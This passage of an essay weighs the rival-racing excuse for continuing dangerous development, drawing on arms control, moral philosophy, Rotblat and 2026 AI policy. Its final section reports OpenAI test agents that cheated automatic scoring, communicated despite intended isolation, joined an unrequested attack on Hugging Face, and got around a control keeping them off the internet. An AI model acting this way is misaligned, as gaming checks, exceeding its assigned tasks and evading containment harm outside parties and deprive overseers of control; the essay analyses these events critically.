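| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Rarely | 17 years | After three months' notice of withdrawal | Small in peacetime, possibly large in war | Not by the Soviet Union |

The same superpowers signed the 1963 test ban treaty and the biological weapons convention less than a decade apart, so distrust alone can't explain why the first held and the second failed. An atmospheric explosion leaves traces that other countries can collect, while a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. As in the formal models, slow detection gives a cheat more time to get ahead.

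Detecting violations does little good once a government no longer minds getting caught, as was the case with the Soviets in August 1961. A required notice period at least gives the other side time to prepare. It also helps if everyone knows what they are waiting for. The biologists were waiting for a conference, but the superpowers after 1959 were waiting for a treaty that might never come.

The gain from cheating also has to look small to the people who would do it. The Soviet Union got little from its biological weapons in peacetime, but the officials and scientists who ran the programme got budgets and laboratories. McDonnell adds that leaders must care more about an agreement's distant benefits than about blaming the other side if it fails. Kennedy's officials no longer had those priorities by the summer of 1961, when they were discussing how to leave the nuclear test moratorium without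 taking the blame.

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they show that the temptation to cheat can vary widely. A country that secretly broke the 1963 treaty could expect to learn from perhaps one explosion before others noticed, while the Soviet biological weapons programme had 17 years.

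## Is it an excuse that someone else would do it anyway?

Continuing development may serve a developer's own aims and still be wrong, because other people bear part of the danger. Developers often reply that the harm will happen whatever they do, so their part in it makes no difference. This is called the replaceability argument. Arms dealers use it about customers who could buy elsewhere, and scientists use it about research that a colleague would take over.

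The excuse works only if someone else would do at least as much harm, at least as soon, whether or not the developer continues. But in a race, what a rival does often depends on what the developer does. Two developers can also run risks at once, so that neither replaces the other. Suppose two developers work independently, and each has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would kill the same bystanders. The bystanders face a 10% risk if only one developer works and a 19% risk if both do. The second developer adds nine percentage points, even though the first would have gone ahead anyway. If the second developer's presence also makes the first hurry, raising its risk to 15%, the total is 23.5%.

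The excuse works better when only the winner's technology is dangerous, because one developer's risk then replaces the other's. Its strength then depends on whose victory would be more dangerous and how much better one victory would be than the other, as in the break-even formula.

### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case of this kind in 1973. In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says that he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but replies that George's refusal won't make the job go away. He also knows that it would go to another young chemist, who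 has no such scruples and would push the research along faster.

Taking the job looks right if only the results matter, because George's family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. George could argue that he was reducing the harm, which is a better argument than saying that someone else would do the work anyway. Developers who describe themselves as more careful than their rivals make the same argument.

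Williams thought George could rightly refuse. His target was utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, separates two objections. The first is that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much, including what others do, so George would have to answer for the other chemist's zeal as if it were his own. The second concerns integrity, meaning living by one's deepest commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from those commitments. If George must give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone keener applies for the job, his convictions hardly guide his life.

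Williams thought integrity could be outweighed. In a companion case, soldiers will shoot 20 captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them himself, which would save the other 19. Williams thought that Jim probably should. So when enough is at stake, a person may have to do something he hates because others would do worse.

Appeals to integrity also work better for employees than for employers. An engineer may have a lifelong objection to a weapon, but it is harder to say what a company would betray by building one. In one respect, George would also have had a better excuse than a developer has. The laboratory had a single vacancy, so he would have kept the other chemist out by taking it, whereas a developer that joins a race doesn't remove its rival.

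### Small shares and joint harms

Two years after Williams, Jonathan Glover and M. J. Scott-Taggart debated the excuse in a symposium called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans and plainly harms that villager. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as they did the first time.

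Glover answered by counting each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm instead of rounding it down to nothing. A bandit who takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of 100 people has taken one lunch, the same amount he stole the first time. Similarly, a single nuclear test might add too little radiation for anyone to trace a death to its fallout, but the tests together may have killed thousands of people.

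Counting each person's fraction of the harm doesn't help when a substitute would do all of it. Glover thought results matter most, so he took this version of the excuse more seriously than Williams did. But he pointed out that people who use it tend to look only at the immediate result. Refusing may also encourage others to refuse, while taking part makes it look normal.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference on its own. To identify the people responsible for such a set, he looked for the smallest group who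 could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two gunmen. If two developers both release a technology, and either could have caused the same catastrophe with it, the group is the two developers.

This argument undermines the excuse "it makes no difference", but not "I make it less bad". A second gunman who fired only to deflect the first one's bullet would be in a different position from one who also fired at the victim. A developer that claims to make the outcome safer therefore needs evidence that its presence lowers the total risk, and a recent safety failure is evidence against that claim.

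### When a whole industry skips a precaution

A developer may also say that nobody else in its industry would stop for such a fault. American courts have long held that following industry custom does not by itself prove that a company took reasonable care, a rule that comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit case about tugboats.

In March 1928, the tugs Hooper and Montrose were each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each lost the last barge in its tow. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and the masters of several other tows had taken shelter after receiving one. The Hooper and the Montrose had no working receivers because their owner supplied none and the crews' private sets were out of order. Only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios.

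Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable all the same. He wrote that what people usually do is good evidence of what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The tugs' owner also could not avoid liability by blaming the barges, which had leaked and had faulty pumps. The court held tug and barge jointly liable for the lost cargo.

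The ruling has limits. Hand found no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't, so his remark about universal disregard went further than the case required. A receiver was also cheap, and a court might be more forgiving about a precaution that would have put the owner out of business. Defenders of racing say that pausing is such a precaution, but they then have to show how much it would cost, which is a different argument from saying that nobody else does it.

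### Supreme emergency

Someone can admit that an act is normally wrong and still plead necessity. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer asked whether Britain could justify bombing German cities in the Second World War with the declared aim of breaking civilian morale. He thought a country could override the rights of innocent people only in what Winston Churchill had called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", and there must be no other way to avert it. Defeat alone isn't horrifying enough, because a country that loses a war may lose only a province or a large sum of money.

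Walzer judged that Britain met these conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and Britain's only means of attack was its bombers, which could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. According to a 1941 study, only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. By July 1942, Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other possibilities. The bombing continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

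Few races in the last century come close to meeting all three conditions. The table's assessments are based on what people could reasonably have believed at the time.

| Race | Horrifying danger? | Imminent? | No other means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Yes | Plausibly | Plausibly, if only a bomb could deter a bomb |
| German atomic bomb, from late 1944 | Yes | No | No longer relevant |
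| Missile gap, 1960 | Yes | Many officials thought so | No; bombers and submarines could retaliate |
| British hydrogen bomb, 1957 | No | A test ban was near, but not an attack | No; Britain had other reactors |
| Moon landing, 1960s | No | At times | No; NASA could pause crewed flights |

A rival's preparations alone don't make a danger imminent. In an earlier chapter about when a state may strike first, Walzer says that the military preparations typical of an arms race aren't a sufficient threat unless they break an agreed limit. Starting a war is graver than building a weapon, so developers may deserve more latitude. But if a rival's preparations were enough to create an emergency, every arms race would be an emergency from beginning to end.

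The third condition applies to the particular shortcut as well as to the project. Fear of Hitler could justify building an atomic bomb quickly without justifying experiments in which physicists held plutonium assemblies apart by hand. After a safety failure, the developer has to show that it can't spare the time to fix the problem.

Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects the supreme emergency exception. He argues that if civilians have a right not to be targets, they keep it when the stakes rise, and that allowing one exception weakens the most valuable restraint on war. He also disputes that Britain stood alone in 1940, since the Commonwealth was helping it, and argues that it had better uses for its forces than bombing cities. Walzer admits to simplifying the history and presents his argument as a thought experiment, but Bellamy objects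 that real leaders always have a better alternative. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the exception as narrow and consistent with the value that Walzer places on political communities. Brian Orend, whom Bellamy also answers, thinks that every choice in such an emergency is seriously wrong. On that view, a developer could have only wrong options to choose from.

All of them are discussing deliberate killing, but developers seldom want anyone to die, so the doctrine of double effect is more relevant. It sometimes permits harm that people foresee but don't intend. Even Bellamy allows leaders in an emergency to take greater risks with civilian lives if they don't intend the harm. Walzer adds that soldiers must actively try to protect civilians and accept some danger to themselves to do it. By the same reasoning, a developer that endangers outsiders should accept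 some delay, and some chance of losing the race, to make them safer.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944. He had overcome his scruples about working on a bomb by reasoning that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he says he decided to leave in October 1944, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The Alsos mission found its evidence in Strasbourg a month later. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

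By then, Rotblat already doubted that Germany was the only target of the project, which had begun as a race against the Germans. His memoir, excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner that March at which General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were still allies.

Rotblat's colleagues gave several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right and meant to discuss the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and left the decision to others.

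These are one man's recollections, some forty years later, of people he disagreed with. Still, none of the reasons he reports depends on beating a rival to the bomb. Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious reason, but the scientists needed to defend it separately from the race, since Japan was not about to build a bomb. Those who feared for their careers were in much the same position as George.

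Rotblat's departure had no effect on the bomb. Glover would have pointed out that it might have influenced other scientists, but security officers prevented that. They had compiled a dossier that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He showed that its details were false, and they let him leave on condition that he kept his reasons to himself. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

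Walzer says that the scientists' own supreme emergency ended in November 1944, but by then they had done most of their work and had no control over its use. People who accept a dangerous project as an emergency measure should therefore decide in advance what would end the emergency and who will then have the power to stop the work.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Consent can make an otherwise wrong risk permissible, but only for people who know roughly what they are accepting. The Apollo astronauts volunteered for a dangerous job, but they did not knowingly accept a danger in rehearsal that NASA itself had missed. The farmers near Windscale did not agree to the risk they faced, and people in other countries usually have even less say.

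A developer might answer that pausing also puts people at risk, because a rival that wins may harm them. Whether this justifies continuing depends partly on how we compare risks to different people. Suppose continuing would expose 1,000 people living near a test site to a 1% chance of death, while pausing would help a dangerous rival and thereby expose a million people elsewhere to an additional 1 in 50,000 chance of death.

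| Choice | People at risk | Risk to each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Pause | 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |

Anyone who adds up expected benefits will favour pressing on, which saves ten lives on average. On other moral views, we compare people's complaints one at a time. Each neighbour could object to a risk 500 times greater than the risk to any of the million, so on these views the developer should pause. This protects small groups from bearing great dangers for everyone else's benefit. But if the rival endangered a billion people instead of a million, each would still have only a tiny complaint, while a pause would lead to about 20,000 deaths.

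The two methods agree when everyone faces the same danger. If pressing on gave each person on Earth a 5% chance of dying and pausing gave each a 7% chance, everyone would have reason to prefer pressing on. So continuing can be easier to defend to outsiders when the danger is shared, if the figures are right. But outsiders would have good reason to distrust figures from a developer that wants to win.

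It also matters who does the harm. If testing kills people near the developer's site, the developer has killed them, but if the developer pauses and the rival later kills people, the rival is primarily responsible. Utilitarians see little difference between the two cases, which is what Williams objected to. But a government has a special duty to protect its own citizens from attack, so it can't dismiss what a rival might do to them as someone else's fault.

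Such a duty doesn't entitle a government to put other people in danger. In April 1940, Britain mined the coastal waters of neutral Norway to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. Churchill had argued that Britain was fighting for small countries everywhere and could therefore override their neutrality. Walzer agrees that Britain had the better cause, but denies that this made Norwegians "the resources of the righteous". Only a supreme emergency could have overridden their rights, and Britain was then trying to shorten the war rather than avoid disaster. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its supply of Swedish ore for the rest of the war.

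### If both rivals offer the same excuse

Each rival can say that it must continue because the other will. If both are right, each one's conduct excuses the other's, and neither is to blame for a danger they could end together. Soviet officials wrongly told their biologists that America was still making biological weapons, but an American weapons scientist could have correctly said the same about the Soviets.

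The symmetry objection doesn't defeat every appeal to a rival, because rivals may not be morally alike. Rotblat's defense of an Allied bomb was stronger than any defense a physicist working for Hitler could have given for a German one, even if both feared losing. But the appeal can't rest only on the rival's persistence, since each side can say the same about the other. It has to rest on premise 3, the claim that the rival's victory would be much worse.

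Almost everyone believes their own side is better than their rivals'. If two rival developers sincerely follow the rule "press on if yours is the better side", both will press on, and at least one will be mistaken. Waldron (2011), in *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?*, makes a related point about law. He argues that people who propose a rule lose control of it once it becomes law, so other governments can use it even if its proponents had only good governments in mind. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, considers whether an enemy could invoke Walzer's exception in the same way. He concludes that Walzer was thinking through what should happen when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints stop working, and was not proposing to change the laws of war.

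A private judgement that one's own side is better may still be correct. Walzer advises distrusting wartime rhetoric and looking for a standard outside it. His own standard was what the Nazis had done to the people they ruled, which neutral observers could check. They could not have found anything comparable in the race to the Moon, or in most contests between companies.

A developer that continues only because its rival will should be willing to promise publicly that it will stop when the rival verifiably does. Refusing to make that promise would suggest that it has some other reason to continue, as many of Rotblat's colleagues did.

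## Does the argument hold for AI developers in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. It meant each agent to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them, without being asked, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

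OpenAI had accidentally set many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents tried to cheat the automatic scoring, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but took part anyway.

Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concedes that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argues that more capable agents with the same disregard for instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

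If he is right, the attack was a safety failure but not quite a near miss, because mainly the AI's limited ability, not luck, kept the harm small. Developers are working to make AI more capable, so past minor accidents are weak evidence of how bad the next one could be.

It is less clear whether competition contributed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Haste could explain this, but so could overconfidence, as in the Apollo fire.

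### The arguments about slowing down

Amodei wants developers to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he again rejected a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

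Only the first reason is the rival argument, and the other two would remain if China stopped tomorrow. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the kind of slowdown he proposes, since limiting everyone's speed would suit a company already near the front. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

President Donald Trump has used China as a reason not to regulate. In May 2026, he called off signing an order on government review of advanced models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a version that kept the review voluntary. In November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. A lead is an odd reason for refusing to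 slow down, because a country that is ahead can slow down somewhat without falling behind.

Other defenders of speed fear a Chinese victory more than an accident. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could later give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this assumes that the government will want to do so, and that China will let the United States get so far ahead without attacking.

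Some of the strongest opposition comes from people who know the companies well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The title contradicts the older chemist's argument to George that a careful person does more good by taking the job.

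### What companies and governments did

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists four practices that the accord recommends.

1. Developers should have internal controls that track dangerous abilities and can block cyberattacks.
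2. A dedicated team should run those controls.
3. An external auditor should check that they work.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

Several of the companies already did some of this. In July, an OpenAI model got around a control meant to keep the company's agents off the internet. The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

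A few days earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Such a channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either side to slow down or to report an accident that the other hasn't noticed.

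OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back on their own. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model had reportedly shown more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it remained one of the leading developers despite holding back a release for safety reasons. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing inside OpenAI, and holding back a release does not reduce that kind of danger.

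Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage, the long first phase called pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei announced in November that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

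Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's next model will be, so the delay could still be worthwhile if the company finds and fixes a problem. It suggests that one developer can postpone its largest training run without falling far behind its competitors.

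Developers have also written the rival argument into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause at the time, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger in such a case.

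OpenAI's conditions are stricter than the usual appeal to a rival because they require evidence and a public statement, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The premise that an extra developer adds little danger also fails when each developer can cause a separate accident. If every developer adopted a clause like OpenAI's, one company's lapse could lead others throughout the industry to loosen their safeguards.

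### Is China running the same race?

Premise 1 of the rival argument is that a rival is pursuing the same thing. This is plainly true of American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build the same kind of system and sell it to the same customers. It is more doubtful that China is racing the United States.

The debate is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and the superintelligence that might follow. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, concluded in 2026 that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In an earlier passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the actual race is mainly between American companies.

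The evidence comes from the Transformer article, which draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A state programme to build AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted effort to do so.

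The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies are building the same kinds of models as American ones. Their companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company can be a rival even if its government has no plan to build superintelligence. So premise 1 holds for Chinese companies, though the evidence for a national drive to superintelligence is poor.

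Published plans could also conceal a secret programme, as Soviet statements once concealed a bomb. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't racing "at any rate in public". But a large secret programme would need chips, electricity and buildings, and analysts can look for those, much as Roland Inlow looked for the construction workers that a huge Soviet missile force would have required.

People with something to gain have exaggerated the threat from China before. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Critics of the race story also have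 industry connections. Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, though the article also criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The claim that a rival is racing could still come true. The Soviet Union approved its own Moon landing only after concluding that the Americans were serious. In 2025, the United States published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

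### How close is the rival?

Premise 2, that the rival is close enough for a pause to matter, is strongest for the American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and any of them could lose customers and staff by pausing for a few months.

Chinese models are some months behind American ones. The gap may be wider than public models suggest, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, but Chinese companies may be holding some back too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress, citing the panic that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. It adds that a project that misjudged how close a race was could take needless risks.

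A lead of some months is enough for a six-week delay but not for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for. He says that this extra time, if it came before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. If American companies alone took that long, they would probably lose their lead. That risk is the best evidence for the rival argument in the contest with China, and it is why Amodei wants to combine pacing with limits on China's access to advanced chips.

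The calculation changes if the follower's speed depends on the leader's. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a standard technique, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as one. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

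Suppose a rival is nine months behind and the leader pauses for six. If the rival keeps its full speed, the lead shrinks to three months. If a third of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader's newest models, and it has already learned what it can from the existing ones, it makes only four months of progress during the pause and the lead shrinks to five months. By the same reasoning, a leader that speeds up and releases better models also speeds up its rival. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

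A leading developer can limit copying by not releasing its best models. But then it can't argue that it must keep developing them to compete for customers, and it still runs the risks of testing them.

### How bad would losing be, and how dangerous is winning?

Premise 3 is that it would be much worse if the rival arrived first. When the rival is China, this premise rests on the observable fact that China is an authoritarian state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that both Altman and Amodei argue that democracies must develop AGI first. How much worse a Chinese victory would be depends on whether being first would bring lasting dominance. If AI is more like electricity, the second country to get it may lose little. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a dictator within the United States.

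The American government's conduct doesn't fit an extreme version of this premise either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, whereas a government that thought a Chinese victory intolerable would probably tighten them. David Sacks defends such sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. This may be sensible trade policy, but on this view the contest is for market share.

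Premise 3 is much weaker when the rivals are both American companies. A company can claim to be more careful than its competitors, and Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the belief that it could reduce the overall danger. But OpenAI's shareholders and Anthropic's would be unlikely to agree on which company's victory would be better for the world.

Premise 5 is that continuing doesn't itself bring a disaster comparable to losing. Developers' statements count against it. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and a company has legal reasons to list every conceivable danger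 in a prospectus. Still, developers are unlikely to invent a risk that makes their own work look reckless.

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, well below the 5% at which pacing becomes possible in Fudenberg and Koh's worked example. A company could therefore accept Hubinger's estimate and still find it profitable to race.

The earlier break-even example shows how much a failure should matter. Suppose a company values a competitor's safe victory at 0.8 of its own, and thinks the competitor's victory would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Before any failure, the company should continue, because 0.8 is below the break-even value of 0.85. If a failure then raises the company's own risk of disaster from 20% to 30%, the break-even value falls to 0.65 if some of the added risk would remain after a pause, and to 0.15 if a pause would fix the fault. Both values are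 below 0.8, so the company should now pause, even though its competitor is as reckless as before.

With the rival's danger back at the original 20%, a government that valued a safe Chinese victory at only 0.3 should pause after a failure only if the pause would repair the fault. So whether to pause depends on what developers could do with the time. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Today's models, he argues, are a "gold mine" for that research. If he is right, the case for slowing down is much stronger now than in 2023.

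### Would the rival stop, and could anyone tell?

Premise 4 is that the rival would not pause too. American companies sometimes hold back without a promise from anyone else, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model and Anthropic did when it delayed one, although neither company stopped its other work. A broader, joint pause may require a change in the law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

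No public offer has tested whether China would join a slowdown. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's statement was easy to make and doesn't show that China would accept limits. But American officials who say that China will never slow down are predicting its response to an offer that the US has not publicly made.

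A promise would mean little without some way to check it. For American companies, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which bank supervisors sometimes get. Anthropic has begun to do this. METR's work at OpenAI shows that outsiders can learn a great deal this way, but also how much they depend on the company. Its investigators spent six days there, received fuller data only after pointing out gaps, and left much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

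METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editing decisions, although it stands by its findings. Evaluators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to go easy on it, and a legal right of access would remove that reason.

Checking on China would be much harder. It may be easiest to limit activities that other countries can detect, as the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did. The largest training runs need big data centres full of advanced chips, but a few researchers can work on better algorithms almost anywhere. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring required, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. So an agreement based on watching data centres could work for a while, but would become less reliable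 over time.

Premise 6, that no milder course would do, is the easiest to test, because developers have already tried several. They have withheld a model, delayed a training run and given outsiders access. Governments can also slow a rival instead of speeding up themselves, and several analysts responded to DeepSeek's success by calling for tighter export controls. Rendall and colleagues think that rivals could work together on safety research even if every other agreement failed, since each would benefit if the first to build superintelligence knew how to control it. These measures may not be enough, but a developer that says it can only race or surrender has to explain why it can't at least take the steps its competitors have taken.

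### Two rivals, two arguments

The table grades each premise separately for the two contests.

| Premise | Between American companies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rival is pursuing the same thing | Strong | Strong for Chinese companies, weak for a national drive to superintelligence |
| 2. It is close enough for a pause to matter | Strong | Weak for a pause of weeks, strong for one of a year or more |
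| 3. Its victory would be much worse | Weak | Plausible, if being first brings lasting dominance |
| 4. It would not pause too | Mixed; some have held back alone | Untested |
| 5. Continuing brings no comparable disaster | Weak | Weak |
| 6. No milder course would do | Weak | Weak |

The first two premises have the most support, as applied to American companies. The sixth has the least support, followed by the fifth, which developers undermine whenever they describe how dangerous their technology could become.

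Public arguments for speed often combine the contest among American companies, where the rivals are close, with the contest against China, where the stakes are higher. A company that fears losing customers next month to a competitor in the same city talks about the survival of democracy. A Chinese victory might be a disaster for democracy, unlike the competitor's, but China is far enough behind that American companies could all stop for several weeks to repair a fault and still be ahead. Each company would still fear losing ground to the others, but the US government could solve that problem by making the same rule for all of them.
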